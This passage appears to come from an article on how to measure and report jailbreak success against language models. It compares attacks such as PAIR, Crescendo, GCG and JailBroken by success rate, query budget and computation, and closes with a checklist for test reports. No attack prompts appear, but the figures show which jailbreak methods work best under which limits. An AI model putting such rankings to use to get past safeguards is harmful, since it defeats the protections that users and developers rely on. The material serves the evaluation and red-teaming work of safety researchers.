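Crescendo moves from fourth place to first only when both the budget and the judge change. FITD's success depends almost entirely on the judge and very little on the budget. ActorBreaker loses much of its success when either one changes.

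The new ranking is specific to the target. Against GPT-5, XTeaming had the highest rate under the strict settings at 25.2%, ahead of Crescendo at 18.3%. The final column is a fairer comparison than the first, but its rates may be too low, because all three judges must agree and a mistake by one is enough to reject a real failure.

### Charging for each attempt

Another approach puts effort into the score itself. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* proposes a step-discounted rate in which a failed attack scores 0 and a successful one scores

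1 − 0.2 × (K/N)²,

where K is the number of calls to the target after the first and N is the maximum. A success on the first call scores 1, a success halfway through the budget scores 0.95, and one at the very end scores 0.8.

The paper compares PAIR, an attack that made as many as 20 calls, with PAP, which made one. PAIR's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.6% on Vicuna, below PAP's 16.2%, and from 31.0% to 24.8% on Mistral, just below PAP's 25.0%.

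These reversals are weak evidence about the attacks. PAIR lost exactly a fifth of its score on all three models tested, the largest loss the formula allows, so every success received the discount for using the full budget. The paper notes that PAIR used all 20 iterations in these experiments. If it had stopped at its first success, the discount would have been smaller.

The discount also appears to depend on each attack's own maximum number of calls, so 20 calls reduce PAIR's score as much as 250 calls reduce that of a third attack, GCG. On a common scale of 250 calls, PAIR would lose about 0.1% of its score and stay ahead of PAP on both models. Reporting the discounted rate next to the ordinary one, as the paper recommends, helps only if readers also know K, N and the stopping rule.

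In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measure effort in computation instead of calls. They add up the arithmetic operations used by the target, the judge and any attacker model, and plot the share of successful attacks against the average computation per request. One summary is the computation at which attacks have succeeded on half the requests, given here in trillions of operations.

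| Target | Attack | Success within ten queries | Computation to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | PAIR | 97% | 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | JailBroken | 94% | 22.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | PAIR | 98% | 31.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | JailBroken | 86% | 21.2 |

PAIR has a higher success rate than JailBroken on both targets, but it needs about 50% to 70% more computation to break half the requests. An attacker would prefer PAIR for breaking as many requests as possible, but JailBroken if computing power were limited.

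The ranking of the models can also change. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had received extra safety training. Under the PAIR attack, the original was more robust when the attack used little computation, and the safety-trained version was more robust when it used more. Under GCG, the safety-trained version did worse throughout, failing on 67% of requests within ten queries, compared with 36% for the original. A comparison using only one attack and one budget could have favored either model.

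Measuring effort by computation can make larger models look harder to attack, because they use more computation for every response even if the attacker needs the same number of attempts. From the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model tested, JailBroken's success rate within ten queries fell only from 99% to 94%, while the computation needed to break half the requests almost tripled. An attacker using a public service doesn't pay directly for the target's computation, so calls or money may be a better measure. Plotting ASR against attempts, and separately stating the computation, calls or money each attempt requires, lets readers use the measure that fits their situation.

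### What a test report should state

- Items removed and why: how many items each check removed, the reason for removing them, and the results of any random sample of them that the tester ran.
- Attempts per item: the full spread as well as the average, with the rule for choosing items and the recorded chances if the report uses weights.
- Stopping rule: the cap on each item, whether the tester set it before seeing results, and whether a run continued after a flag turned out to be false.
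- Judge error rate: false alarms and missed failures on this target and attack, how many responses people read, and how many flagged failures they confirmed.
- Total cost: calls to the target, attacker model and judge, along with computation or money and hours of human work, including the pilot and any discarded attempts.
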